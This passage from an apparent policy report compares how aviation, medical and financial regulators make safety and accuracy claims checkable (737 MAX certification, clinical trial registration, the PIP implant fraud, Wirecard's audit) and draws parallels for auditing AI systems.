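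Boeing had evidence that its assumption was wrong. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and found the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not share that result with the FAA, and pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that the House investigation concluded Boeing had "withheld crucial information" from the FAA, its customers and pilots. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the investigation's report, which the committee's Republican members called partisan.

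If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule would have barred a design in which one faulty sensor could cause it. More software testing against the existing requirements would probably not have helped, because the program responded to the false reading as its designers intended. The wrong assumption about pilots entered during the hazard assessment, where engineers rely heavily on judgement, and it weakened every later requirement.

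Authorised representatives might have challenged the assumption or told the FAA about the simulator result. But in Boeing's 2016 survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show that pressure changed any particular decision on MCAS, but it does show that many of the people acting for the regulator did not feel free to raise concerns. The House report identified "conflicted representation" as one of the main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

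Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee replied that two deadly crashes of a "compliant" aircraft were clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed system. Both positions could be right, because an aircraft can meet every requirement derived from a hazard assessment even if the assessment is wrong.

#### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. Under the Act, the FAA must approve individual representatives, and company managers may not interfere with their work. The Act also limits the FAA's power to delegate decisions on critical design features before the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions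 about how people will behave.

In its 2024 guidance, the FAA puts another part of the Act into practice by asking manufacturers to document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly. These changes address what went wrong with MCAS, but the Act kept delegation, and the representatives still work for the manufacturer.

### Learning from accidents and near misses

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents independently of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer and the airline. It aims to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. This gives witnesses and companies less reason to hide mistakes. But the board can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to make them.

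Acting on a safety recommendation can take decades. The 2024 version of the rule addresses four NTSB recommendations. Two date from 1999 and concern backup systems for the rudder and jammed flight controls, and one from 2002 concerns worn parts. In the fourth, from 2014, the NTSB asked the FAA to train its engineers to ensure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in 2017, but did not publish the guidance addressing this recommendation until 2024.

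The rule on hidden failures, which determined the 100-hour check in the reverser example, also took years to introduce. An advisory group recommended consistent rules in 2010, Europe adopted them in 2020, and the FAA followed in 2024. The FAA had acknowledged that its previous regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one other failure could cause a catastrophe.

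Investigations can also come too late to prevent another crash. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive to airlines, but the aircraft kept flying. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

Accidents are rare, so regulators also need to hear about near misses. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report them to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. FAA regulations prohibit the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

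People are much more willing to admit a mistake to an agency that cannot punish them. Their reports can reveal a confusing runway sign or a misleading instrument before it causes a fatal accident, but not how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. An FAA promise not to punish people does little to protect an engineer who fears her own employer, as many of Boeing's representatives apparently did.

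### Machine-learned components in 2026

Aviation's software standards work much less well for components that learn from data, such as a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. A European report on neural networks in aviation, quoted by Zietsman, describes the link between the networks' requirements and their implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

Zietsman attributes part of the difficulty to systems that give different answers to the same input. Many language models do this, but a network with fixed weights can give the same answer every time. The more general difficulty is that training sets the network's weights, often millions of them, and no requirement explains any one weight's value, so an engineer can't trace the network's behaviour back to requirements in the way DO-178C expects. Testers also learn little from structural coverage, because the program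 that runs a network mostly repeats the same simple calculations, and one image may exercise every line of code.

European bodies are developing alternatives. EUROCAE set December 2026 as its target for ED-324, which Zietsman describes as the first dedicated aviation standard for AI. EASA has proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Zietsman, who promotes his own method for checking the documents that govern AI systems, criticises both for not saying what such documents must contain.

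ED-324 changes what the manufacturer has to demonstrate. It emphasises a complete description of the conditions in which the component will operate, rather than a complete set of software requirements. For the runway detector, those conditions might include runway type, weather and time of day. Engineers trace the origins of the data and the trained model instead of each piece of code. They also set statistical limits on the network's errors, since they can't specify its exact response to every image.

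The 3/n rule also limits what image tests can show. If a runway detector makes no mistakes on 300,000 independent test images, its developer can claim an error rate below about 1 in 100,000 per image. At ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, that rate would still allow about one error every three hours. Consecutive images are much alike, which makes the true hourly rate hard to calculate, but the test falls far short of demonstrating a rate of one in a billion per hour.

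Manufacturers can apply the same fail-safe principle as in the reverser so that the network doesn't need to be as reliable. For example, a conventional program certified under DO-178C could compare the detected runway with the aircraft's navigation data and reject the result if the two disagree. This requires an independent way to recognise a wrong answer, which is easier for a runway at a known location than for many of the tasks people give frontier AI.

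## How does medicine make claims about safety and benefit checkable?

Engineers can often predict how an aircraft part will behave from records of similar parts, but nobody can predict from a drug's chemistry how many heart attacks it will prevent. Medical regulators therefore rely on trials in patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects companies to decide what they will measure before seeing results, and to keep records that an inspector can trace to individual patients. Europe checks medical devices differently, through certification bodies that manufacturers choose. One French manufacturer put unapproved silicone in breast implants for more than seven years while its certifier kept renewing its certificates.

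### What it means for a drug to work

Under a 1938 law, American drug makers had to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Manufacturers now also had to show effectiveness through "adequate and well-controlled studies", as the FDA later summarised it.

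According to a court opinion at FindLaw, the FDA told Hynson, the maker of a drug called Lutrexin, that its studies were too poorly controlled to justify its claims, but let the drug onto the market because the 1938 law allowed the agency to judge only safety. After the law changed in 1962, Hynson submitted evidence that Lutrexin worked. An expert panel found that the evidence did not meet the new requirements, and the FDA gave notice that it intended to withdraw approval. Makers of older drugs had two years before the agency could remove a product solely for lack of evidence that it worked, according to a court opinion at Justia.

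The statute requires "substantial evidence", meaning studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect claimed on its label. It doesn't set a minimum size for the effect or a minimum number of patients. FDA regulations and guidance supply much of that detail. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance document, lists the main features of an acceptable study: a suitable comparison group, a fair way of assigning patients to treatment, measures against bias, a well-defined measure of patients' response, and a sound analysis. Without a comparison group, for example, a useless cold remedy would appear to work, because most people with colds get better anyway.

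The FDA has interpreted the law as generally requiring two such trials, though the statute also lets it accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence". Under the 2026 draft, companies could support a single trial with earlier trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or with only early-phase evidence if the single trial is persuasive enough.

The number of trials matters because a useless drug can appear to work by chance. By convention, the chance of this happening in a single trial is set at 2.5 percent. If companies test 1,000 drugs of which 100 work, and each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time, single trials will produce 90 real successes and about 22 false ones, so about a fifth of the drugs that seem to work will be useless. If every drug has to succeed in two trials, on average 81 working drugs and fewer than one useless drug will pass. The draft warns that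 the usual 2.5 percent threshold may be too lenient for a single trial of a drug that was unlikely to work.

Approval also depends on safety. Since all drugs have adverse effects, the FDA asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Trials detect common side effects much better than rare ones. Even if no one in a trial of 3,000 patients develops liver failure, by the 3/n rule there could still be hundreds of cases among a million later users. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports from doctors after a drug or device reaches the market.

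### How a trial becomes evidence

A company that wants to show that a new pill prevents heart attacks writes a protocol before it enrols anyone in a trial. The protocol sets out who may take part, how long they will take the pill and what the researchers will measure. It also names a primary endpoint, the result that determines whether the trial succeeds or fails. For this pill, the endpoint might be the share of patients who have a heart attack or stroke, or die of heart disease, within three years.

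The company has to choose the endpoint early because researchers who measure enough things will usually find something that improved. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless pill, and each has a 2.5 percent chance of showing a false benefit, the chance of at least one false benefit is about 40 percent (1 − 0.975²⁰). They could then report that outcome as if it had been the purpose of the trial. The FDA also wants the company to specify the main analysis beforehand, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the results.

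Public registration makes it harder for a company to change a trial's protocol unnoticed. The company enters the trial's design and endpoints in a registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government site that keeps dated earlier versions of each entry. Anyone can then compare the endpoint originally registered with the one in the published paper.

#### Records and audit trails

The company must also be able to show that its data came from real patients. When a patient in the trial arrives at hospital with chest pain, the staff record the symptoms, an electrocardiogram and a blood test in what are called source records. Trial staff then copy the relevant details into the company's database, and the event is counted as one of perhaps 300 heart attacks in the final analysis.

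Regulators expect source records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, a list that trial staff remember by the acronym ALCOA. "Attributable" means that a reader can tell who made the entry, and "contemporaneous" means that the person made it at the time. A nurse who fills in a week of blood-pressure readings on Friday breaks the contemporaneous requirement even if every number is right, because nobody can later tell whether she remembered the readings or made them up.

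The FDA's regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires a computer-generated audit trail that shows who created, changed or deleted an entry, and when. A correction must not hide the original. If somebody changes "heart attack" to "chest pain" shortly before the analysis, an inspector can see both versions and ask why.

Staff must also record departures from the protocol. *A Protocol for a Feasibility and Acceptability Study*, the plan for a dental-health trial among low-income Chinese Americans, defines a deviation as any failure by patients, researchers or staff to comply with the protocol. It requires the researchers to address every deviation in the patient's source documents and promptly report it to the funder and the local ethics board.

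#### Inspection

FDA regulations require companies and doctors who run drug trials to let the agency's inspectors see and copy their records. Inspectors usually visit only some of the hospitals in a trial, where they compare the data the company submitted for a number of patients with the original charts. They can also check that the patients existed, agreed to take part and met the entry conditions, and that the hospital can account for its supply of the drug. If the records don't support the data, the FDA can disregard that hospital's results or bar the doctor from testing experimental drugs.

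A drug trial therefore has all six elements of a verifiable obligation, and the consequence is unusually strong because the company can't sell the drug without approval. A doctor could still escape detection by inventing patients carefully enough that the charts match the database. Honest researchers can also run a trial so badly that it proves little. The FDA gives the example of a randomised trial in which so many patients drop out that the missing results could have changed the answer. A reviewer can find this problem in good records but can't recover the missing results from them.

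### What registration changed

The best-known evidence on registration comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They looked for every large trial (direct costs above $500,000 a year) of a drug or dietary supplement for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded between 1970 and 2012, and found 55. The treatment produced a statistically significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

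ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones. Without registration, researchers had more freedom to measure several outcomes and emphasise the most successful. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, so almost half might have claimed success if researchers could have chosen which outcome to emphasise after seeing the results.

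Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the change. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective older ones, which are harder to beat than a placebo, but the share using placebos barely changed, from 60 to 64 percent. Of the 25 later trials, 23 had some industry support, but that should have made favourable results more likely. Selective publication is also an unlikely cause, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. Improvements in ordinary heart care, which left less for a new treatment to add, are harder to dismiss, as is the institute's closer involvement in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their design can't show that registration caused the change.

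The list of trials suggests another reason for caution, because 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so many had probably started before the registry existed. For those trials, registration before publication may have discouraged researchers from switching outcomes, but it could not have committed them to outcomes before the first patient enrolled.

The earlier trials also tended to measure outcomes that were easier to improve. Ten of the 17 successful early trials measured outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing deaths. But this difference doesn't account for the whole decline. Among trials whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event such as a stroke, about 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000, compared with 1 of 21 afterwards.

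Studies of other trials give mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89 percent) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64 percent). The gap was smaller between trials registered before anyone had measured the primary outcome and all the others, at 64 versus 76 percent, and the paper does not treat it as statistically significant. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found almost no difference among 169 acupuncture trials, with significant results in 53 percent of registered trials and 56 percent of unregistered ones. Registration probably made some selective reporting harder, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the fall in Kaplan and Irvin's sample.

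Registration also helps only if someone compares the registry entry with the published paper. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined late-stage trials in high-impact journals and found at least one discrepancy between the registry results and the published results in 74 percent of them. Some researchers register too late for the entry to constrain them. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* surveyed 362 trials in journals on digestive and liver disease and found that 312 were registered, a fifth of them retrospectively.

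### A precise duty with weak enforcement

American law also requires the organisers of certain trials of FDA-regulated drugs, biological products and devices to publish a summary of their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. According to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, most of the more than 500,000 studies on the site fall outside this requirement, including observational studies and the earliest drug trials.

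For trials that qualify, a named responsible party, usually the sponsor, must generally report results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the primary outcome. The deadline applies whether or not a journal publishes the trial. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*, a study of brain-cancer research, notes that a 2016 regulation let the FDA fine those who fail to comply. The fines can exceed $10,000 a day if a sponsor ignores a warning.

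DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre used the registry's own data in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) to identify 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41 percent of these trials, and for 64 percent when late reports were included. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance only in April 2021, more than four years after the regulation took effect.

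A newer study is less damning but measures something different. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials with primary completion dates from 2014 to 2017. Researchers had posted results in the registry for 46 percent of the trials. For 81 percent, they had made results public within five years in some form, including journal articles and conference abstracts. The law didn't require reporting for many of these trials, so the figures measure how often results are made public, not compliance with the law.

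The difficulty here is enforcement, since breaches are easy to detect. A trial's completion date and the date its results were posted are both public, so a few academics with a computer could find thousands of apparent breaches. *How to Get All Trials Reported* (Goldacre, 2015) had already called for routine audits and for holding individuals accountable for missing results. But the academics who published such audits had no power to fine anyone, and the agency with that power seldom used it. A company seeking approval for a drug has a far stronger reason to give the FDA its data than a university has to post the results of a finished trial.

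### European device certificates and the PIP fraud

In Europe, the maker of a high-risk medical device needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated to assess devices. The notified body reviews the design and audits the manufacturer's quality system, the procedures meant to make every device match the approved design. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

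The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. PIP's approved design for silicone breast implants specified a gel from the supplier NuSil. A criminal investigation established that PIP began using an unapproved gel in October 2002. The European Commission described this gel as industrial silicone, and estimated that 400,000 PIP silicone implants were sold worldwide.

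TÜV Rheinland visited the breast implant manufacturer PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). TÜV Rheinland never ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP gave the auditors extensive documents about its supposed use of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that the company's role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products".

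PIP had left evidence in its own accounts. According to the French supreme court, the Cour de cassation (2023), the company deleted purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records but did not falsify its purchases from NuSil. The NuSil purchases had dropped sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. An auditor who compared gel purchases with implant production would have seen that the implants contained something else. The judgments differ on how close the auditors came to making this comparison. According to the European court's account, TÜV Rheinland never inspected business records, while the French court noted that auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department during visits from November 2004 onwards.

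#### How the fraud came to light

ANSM's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company* (2020), a review by the French health products regulator, traces the discovery of unapproved gel in the company's implants to surgeons and an informant. Health professionals submitted 8 reports of problems with the implants in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009, many of them about ruptures. One surgeon wrote repeatedly and got no reply. Officials analysed the 2008 reports only in mid-2009, once they had the sales figures needed to calculate a rate. They questioned the company in late 2009 and found the gel during an inspection in March 2010.

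Rupture reports gave poor warning of the problems with PIP's implants. Until 2009, PIP's reported rupture rate looked similar to other manufacturers', partly because surgeons reported so few cases. After France suspended the implants, reports increased elevenfold, and many of them concerned ruptures from 2008 and 2009. Later tests found that the gel irritated tissue and varied from batch to batch, but did not establish that it caused cancer.

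It is less clear whether a surprise visit would have exposed PIP sooner. ANSM saw "no obvious reason" to think so, given how elaborate the fraud was. The Cour de cassation upheld a finding that such a visit would necessarily have uncovered the switch to unapproved gel, because employees hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The court's account is more convincing because it rests on how the concealment worked, and because ANSM was reviewing the record of French health authorities that had not inspected PIP between 2001 and 2010.

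#### Who should have looked

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. According to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants*, German courts unanimously found that the firm had met its obligations.

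The French court reached a different result in May 2023. It agreed that the missing gel purchases were an obvious warning sign and that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty of vigilance. But it overturned the part of the judgment that held the firm responsible for implants certified from April 2001, before the fraud began, and sent the remaining questions to a court in Lyon. The clearest warning sign in PIP's case was in its records, which the old directive required a notified body to check only if there was already a warning sign.

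#### New rules on surprise visits

The European Commission responded with advice in 2013, and the European Union followed with a binding regulation in 2017. The table compares the directive that applied to PIP with the *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* and *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*.

| Check | Directive in PIP's time | 2013 recommendation | 2017 regulation |
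|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced visits | Allowed, with no general duty | At least every three years | At least every five years, at random |
| Device samples | No general duty | Check a recent sample, with a test if necessary | Test a sample from production, or take samples from the market |
| Quantities of material | No general duty | Compare with finished products, particularly where a swap could be dangerous | Compare "where appropriate", for the highest-risk devices |
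| Legal force | Binding | Advice only | Binding |

The European Commission's recommendation also advises notified bodies to send at least two auditors for at least a day, and to get an open-dated invitation if they need a visa. Manufacturers should tell notified bodies when production lines will be idle, so that auditors don't visit then. Under the European Union's regulation, if a sample doesn't match the approved design, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

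A test of the gel would have caught PIP even if its paperwork had been perfect. Random visits give weaker protection than they may appear to in the table, because a manufacturer could cheat for almost five years before the first one. But the regulation also requires an audit every year, announced or unannounced, and an auditor can compare purchases with production at any of these audits.

The European Union may relax the rule. In December 2025 the Commission proposed limiting unannounced audits to "for-cause" ones, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). The UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* adds that certificates, now valid for at most five years, would generally no longer expire. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*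 reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal.

MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device manufacturers, argues that notified bodies could then concentrate on companies with a poor record or worrying reports from the market. *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German inspection firms' association TÜV-Verband, calls the change a danger to patients. Both groups have money at stake, since manufacturers pay for the audits and inspection firms sell them. Targeted audits make sense for most devices but work badly against competent fraud. PIP's reported rupture rate did not stand out until about seven years after the company switched gels, so before then an auditor who needed a reason to investigate would have had to find it in the purchasing records.

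### Updating an AI device without a new application

Approval normally applies to a particular version of a product. This works for an implant but not for software that learns from data, which its maker may want to retrain every few months. In the United States, the maker of an approved device usually needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that had to apply for each retraining might leave a known weakness in place for a long time.

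Congress addressed this in December 2022 by giving the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its original application. Once the FDA has authorised it, the maker may carry out the changes it describes without applying again. FDA guidance from December 2024 sets out three parts:

- A description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
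- A modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version and release it, with pass marks set in advance.
- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might interact.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software guides a nurse in moving an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In one study, eight nurses who were not ultrasound specialists used it on 240 patients, and cardiologists judged the images good enough to assess the heart's main pumping chamber in about 99 percent of the patients. The FDA later singled out the device because its maker had included a plan for future modifications.

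For software of this kind, a plan might let the maker retrain the model to work with another brand of ultrasound machine. The plan would specify where the new scans will come from and how the maker will keep test scans separate from training scans. It might require usable images from at least 95 percent of patients overall and 90 percent of patients with obesity. If the retrained version achieves 97 percent overall but only 86 percent for patients with obesity, the maker can't release it under the plan, even though the average has improved. The maker would also need a new application to have the software diagnose heart failure instead of guiding the probe, because that is a different use.

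The pass mark in such a plan works like a primary endpoint, since the maker commits to it before seeing the result. But the checking is weaker than for a new drug. The maker runs the tests and decides whether the update passed, and the FDA may see the records only if it later inspects the company. The plan also covers only changes the maker foresaw.

Europe may adopt a similar system. Under the Commission's 2025 proposal, a manufacturer could agree on a plan with its notified body and then make the specified changes without prior notification, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. Such plans are easiest to write for a device with one stated use and a measurable result, which general-purpose AI models don't have.

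## How does finance check what companies say about themselves?

A company claims that its annual accounts fairly present its finances. Auditors split this broad claim into narrower ones, such as that the cash exists and that no debts are missing, and seek evidence for each, preferably from outside the company. In the United States, a public board inspects the auditors. Banks also have independent staff check their statistical models for lending and trading, which is the closest existing equivalent to a regime for checking AI models.

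### Five claims inside one

Suppose a bicycle wholesaler's accounts list $30 million of receivables, the money that shops owe it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. *AS 1105*, its standard on evidence, sorts the claims behind such figures into five "assertions".

| Assertion | What the wholesaler claims | How the claim could be false | Evidence an auditor could seek |
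|---|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Customers really owe this money | A manager invented an invoice | A reply from the customer |
| Completeness | The accounts include all its debts | Nobody entered a supplier's bill | Payments made after the year-end |
| Valuation or allocation | The amounts are right | A customer that owes $1 million is nearly bankrupt | The customer's payment history |
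| Rights and obligations | It owns the bicycles in its warehouse | The manufacturer owns them until a shop buys them | Purchase contracts |
| Presentation and disclosure | The accounts classify and describe everything properly | A loan due in March appears as long-term debt | The loan agreement |

Evidence for one assertion may be useless for another. A customer's letter confirming that it owes $1 million shows that the debt exists, but not that the customer can pay. Counting the bicycles in a company's warehouse shows that they are there, but not who owns them. Auditors therefore plan separate tests for each assertion, so when they find a problem they can say which assertion is in doubt. AI developers and regulators have not agreed on a comparable list of assertions behind the claim that an AI system is safe.

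### Why outside evidence counts for more

AS 1105 ranks evidence by where it comes from and how the auditor got it. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained indirectly, and an original document is better than a copy. Asking the company's staff is never enough by itself to settle an important assertion. An auditor can't make up for weak evidence by collecting more of the same kind, so assurances from ten managers about a customer's debt can't replace a reply from the customer.

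The wholesaler's managers may have a motive to overstate sales, such as a loan or bonus that depends on them, while a shop has little reason to confirm a debt it doesn't owe.

A confirmation is a written answer that an auditor gets directly from an outsider. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses which items to confirm, sends the requests and receives the replies. The company must not handle the messages, because it could alter them. The auditor can ask a customer to agree with a stated balance or to fill in the amount on a blank form. A blank form may give better evidence, since the customer has to look up the figure, but fewer customers reply. A request that asks for an answer only if the figure is wrong gives much weaker evidence, because a customer who doesn't reply may not have opened the letter.

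The rule is stricter for cash than for receivables. If a bank or another third party holds a company's cash, the auditor should confirm it with the holder or look directly at the holder's records, for example on the bank's secure website. For receivables, an auditor whose past requests have gone unanswered may use documents such as shipping records instead.

#### Wirecard's missing cash

Wirecard was a German payments company that joined the DAX, the country's main share index, in 2018. It reported large cash balances that trustees supposedly held in Asia, and the accounting firm EY approved its accounts for about a decade. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the accounts for 2019 because it could not confirm that two Philippine banks held €1.9 billion of Wirecard's cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet. Both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents showing otherwise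 were false. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency the same week.

In earlier years, Wirecard had said much of the cash was in Singapore. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY did not check directly with the Singapore bank between 2016 and 2018, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. Whoever supplies a screenshot of a bank balance controls what the auditor sees, even though the bank's name makes it look like outside evidence.

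EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving people in several countries. AS 1105 doesn't expect auditors to be experts in spotting forgeries. That would be a fair defence for an auditor who wrote to the bank and got a convincing false reply, but it is a poor excuse for not writing to the bank. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its Wirecard audits and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients.

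AS 2310 never applied to Wirecard, because it covers only financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025. Bramwell reports in *AICPA’s Auditing Board Updates Confirmation Standards* that the American Institute of CPAs, whose standards cover audits of private companies, has also told auditors to confirm cash held by third parties unless certain conditions exist. Even a direct request can fail if the wrong person answers it, and one of the Philippine banks blamed a rogue employee for a false certificate. To reduce this risk, AS 2310 directs auditors to consider whether the person confirming has a reason to mislead them, and to be suspicious of a reply from an unexpected address.

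### How large an error matters

Auditors look for material errors, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, rather than every mistake. Many start from a rule of thumb that sets the threshold at 5 percent of profit. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, warned against relying on that figure alone in a bulletin in the Federal Register (1999). A much smaller error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit or hides a missed forecast. Managers also often defend an error above 5 percent as immaterial by arguing that profit was unusually low that year.

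If the bicycle wholesaler made $15 million in profit, 5 percent of that is $750,000. Its auditor might allow at most $600,000 of error in the receivables, to leave room for errors elsewhere.

Checking every invoice would usually cost too much. An earlier version of the PCAOB's sampling standard justified accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost and time of a full check against the harm from a wrong conclusion. According to a superseded PCAOB paragraph, an auditor choosing a sample size considers how much error is tolerable, how much risk of wrongly passing the accounts is acceptable, and what the invoices are like.

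One common method treats the $30 million as 30 million separate dollars. The auditor picks a random starting point, selects every 200,000th dollar, and checks the invoices that those 150 dollars belong to. An invoice for $200,000 is certain to be in the sample, while one for $2,000 has a 1 percent chance.

If all 150 dollars are genuine, the 3/n rule from software testing gives the result. The auditor can be 95 percent confident that no more than 3/150, or 2 percent, of the dollars are false:

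0.02 × $30 million = $600,000.

That is exactly the limit, so the receivables pass. If one of the 150 dollars belongs to an invented invoice, the best estimate of the total overstatement is only $200,000 (1/150 of $30 million). But the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.74, so the upper bound becomes

4.74/150 × $30 million = $948,000.

The auditor can no longer rule out a material error, so she has to test more invoices or get the company to investigate and correct its figures. She also has to find out who faked the invoice, since that person may have faked others.

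These calculations depend on random selection. AS 1105 also lets auditors choose suspicious invoices, or all those above a certain size, but they can't project the results onto the rest. The calculations also need a common unit. Illinois's frontier AI law requires auditors to report "material" deviations from a developer's framework, but a skipped safety test has no dollar value from which to calculate 5 percent.

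### Finding what nobody recorded

The sample of dollars can reveal an invented invoice but cannot reveal a missing one, because an unrecorded bill adds no dollars to the total. This makes completeness the hardest assertion to check. An auditor tests existence by starting with an entry in the accounts and looking for the event behind it, but has to test completeness by finding an event outside the accounts and checking whether it was recorded.

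To check the wholesaler's debts, the auditor could list the payments it made in January and February and find out which were for goods that arrived before the end of December. If the wholesaler paid $400,000 on January 20 for bicycles delivered on December 12, the debt should be in the December accounts. The auditor could also write to regular suppliers, including those the company says it owes nothing. When she asks the company's banks to confirm its cash, she could ask them about loans, credit lines and guarantees too, as AS 2310 tells auditors to consider doing.

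Auditors also compare the accounts with physical quantities. If the warehouse received 50,000 bicycles but the company recorded buying only 42,000, somebody has to explain the other 8,000. Such a comparison could have exposed the fraud at the French implant maker PIP. An auditor might similarly look for an AI developer's undeclared training runs by comparing the developer's computing use with its list of runs.

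All these methods need a trace that the company doesn't control or forgot to remove. An auditor can't write to a lender she has never heard of. Auditors also ask managers to sign a letter saying they have disclosed everything, but managers who are hiding a debt will probably sign it.

Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001, kept large debts off its balance sheet by placing them in partnerships that it treated as separate businesses. Its accounts mentioned some of these partnerships, but in notes that few readers could follow. Investors who looked only at the balance sheet could not see how much the company might have to repay.

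### What Congress added after Enron

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after Enron's collapse and a larger accounting fraud at the telecommunications company WorldCom. The Act requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially untrue statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if the violation is wilful. Certification adds no outside evidence, but it makes it harder for executives to deny responsibility for the accounts later.

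Managers must also assess each year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, the auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. One control at the wholesaler might be that the salesperson who brings in a customer can't approve that customer's credit. The auditor could pick 40 customers added over the year and check who approved each one. Companies have complained about the cost of these audits, and Congress later exempted many smaller companies. But auditors depend heavily on the company's own records, which are more trustworthy if nobody can change them alone.

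In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars audit firms from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems, valuations and internal audit. A firm that designed a client's accounting system, for example, would later be judging its own work. Auditors may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves it. The committee also now hires the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor's fees.

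The Act also created the PCAOB, which registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects audits and punishes breaches. John Coates, a former general counsel of the SEC, told Congress in 2025 that auditors' previous overseers were "largely toothless, self-regulatory bodies", according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shadow SEC Statement No. 5*.

### How often auditors fall short

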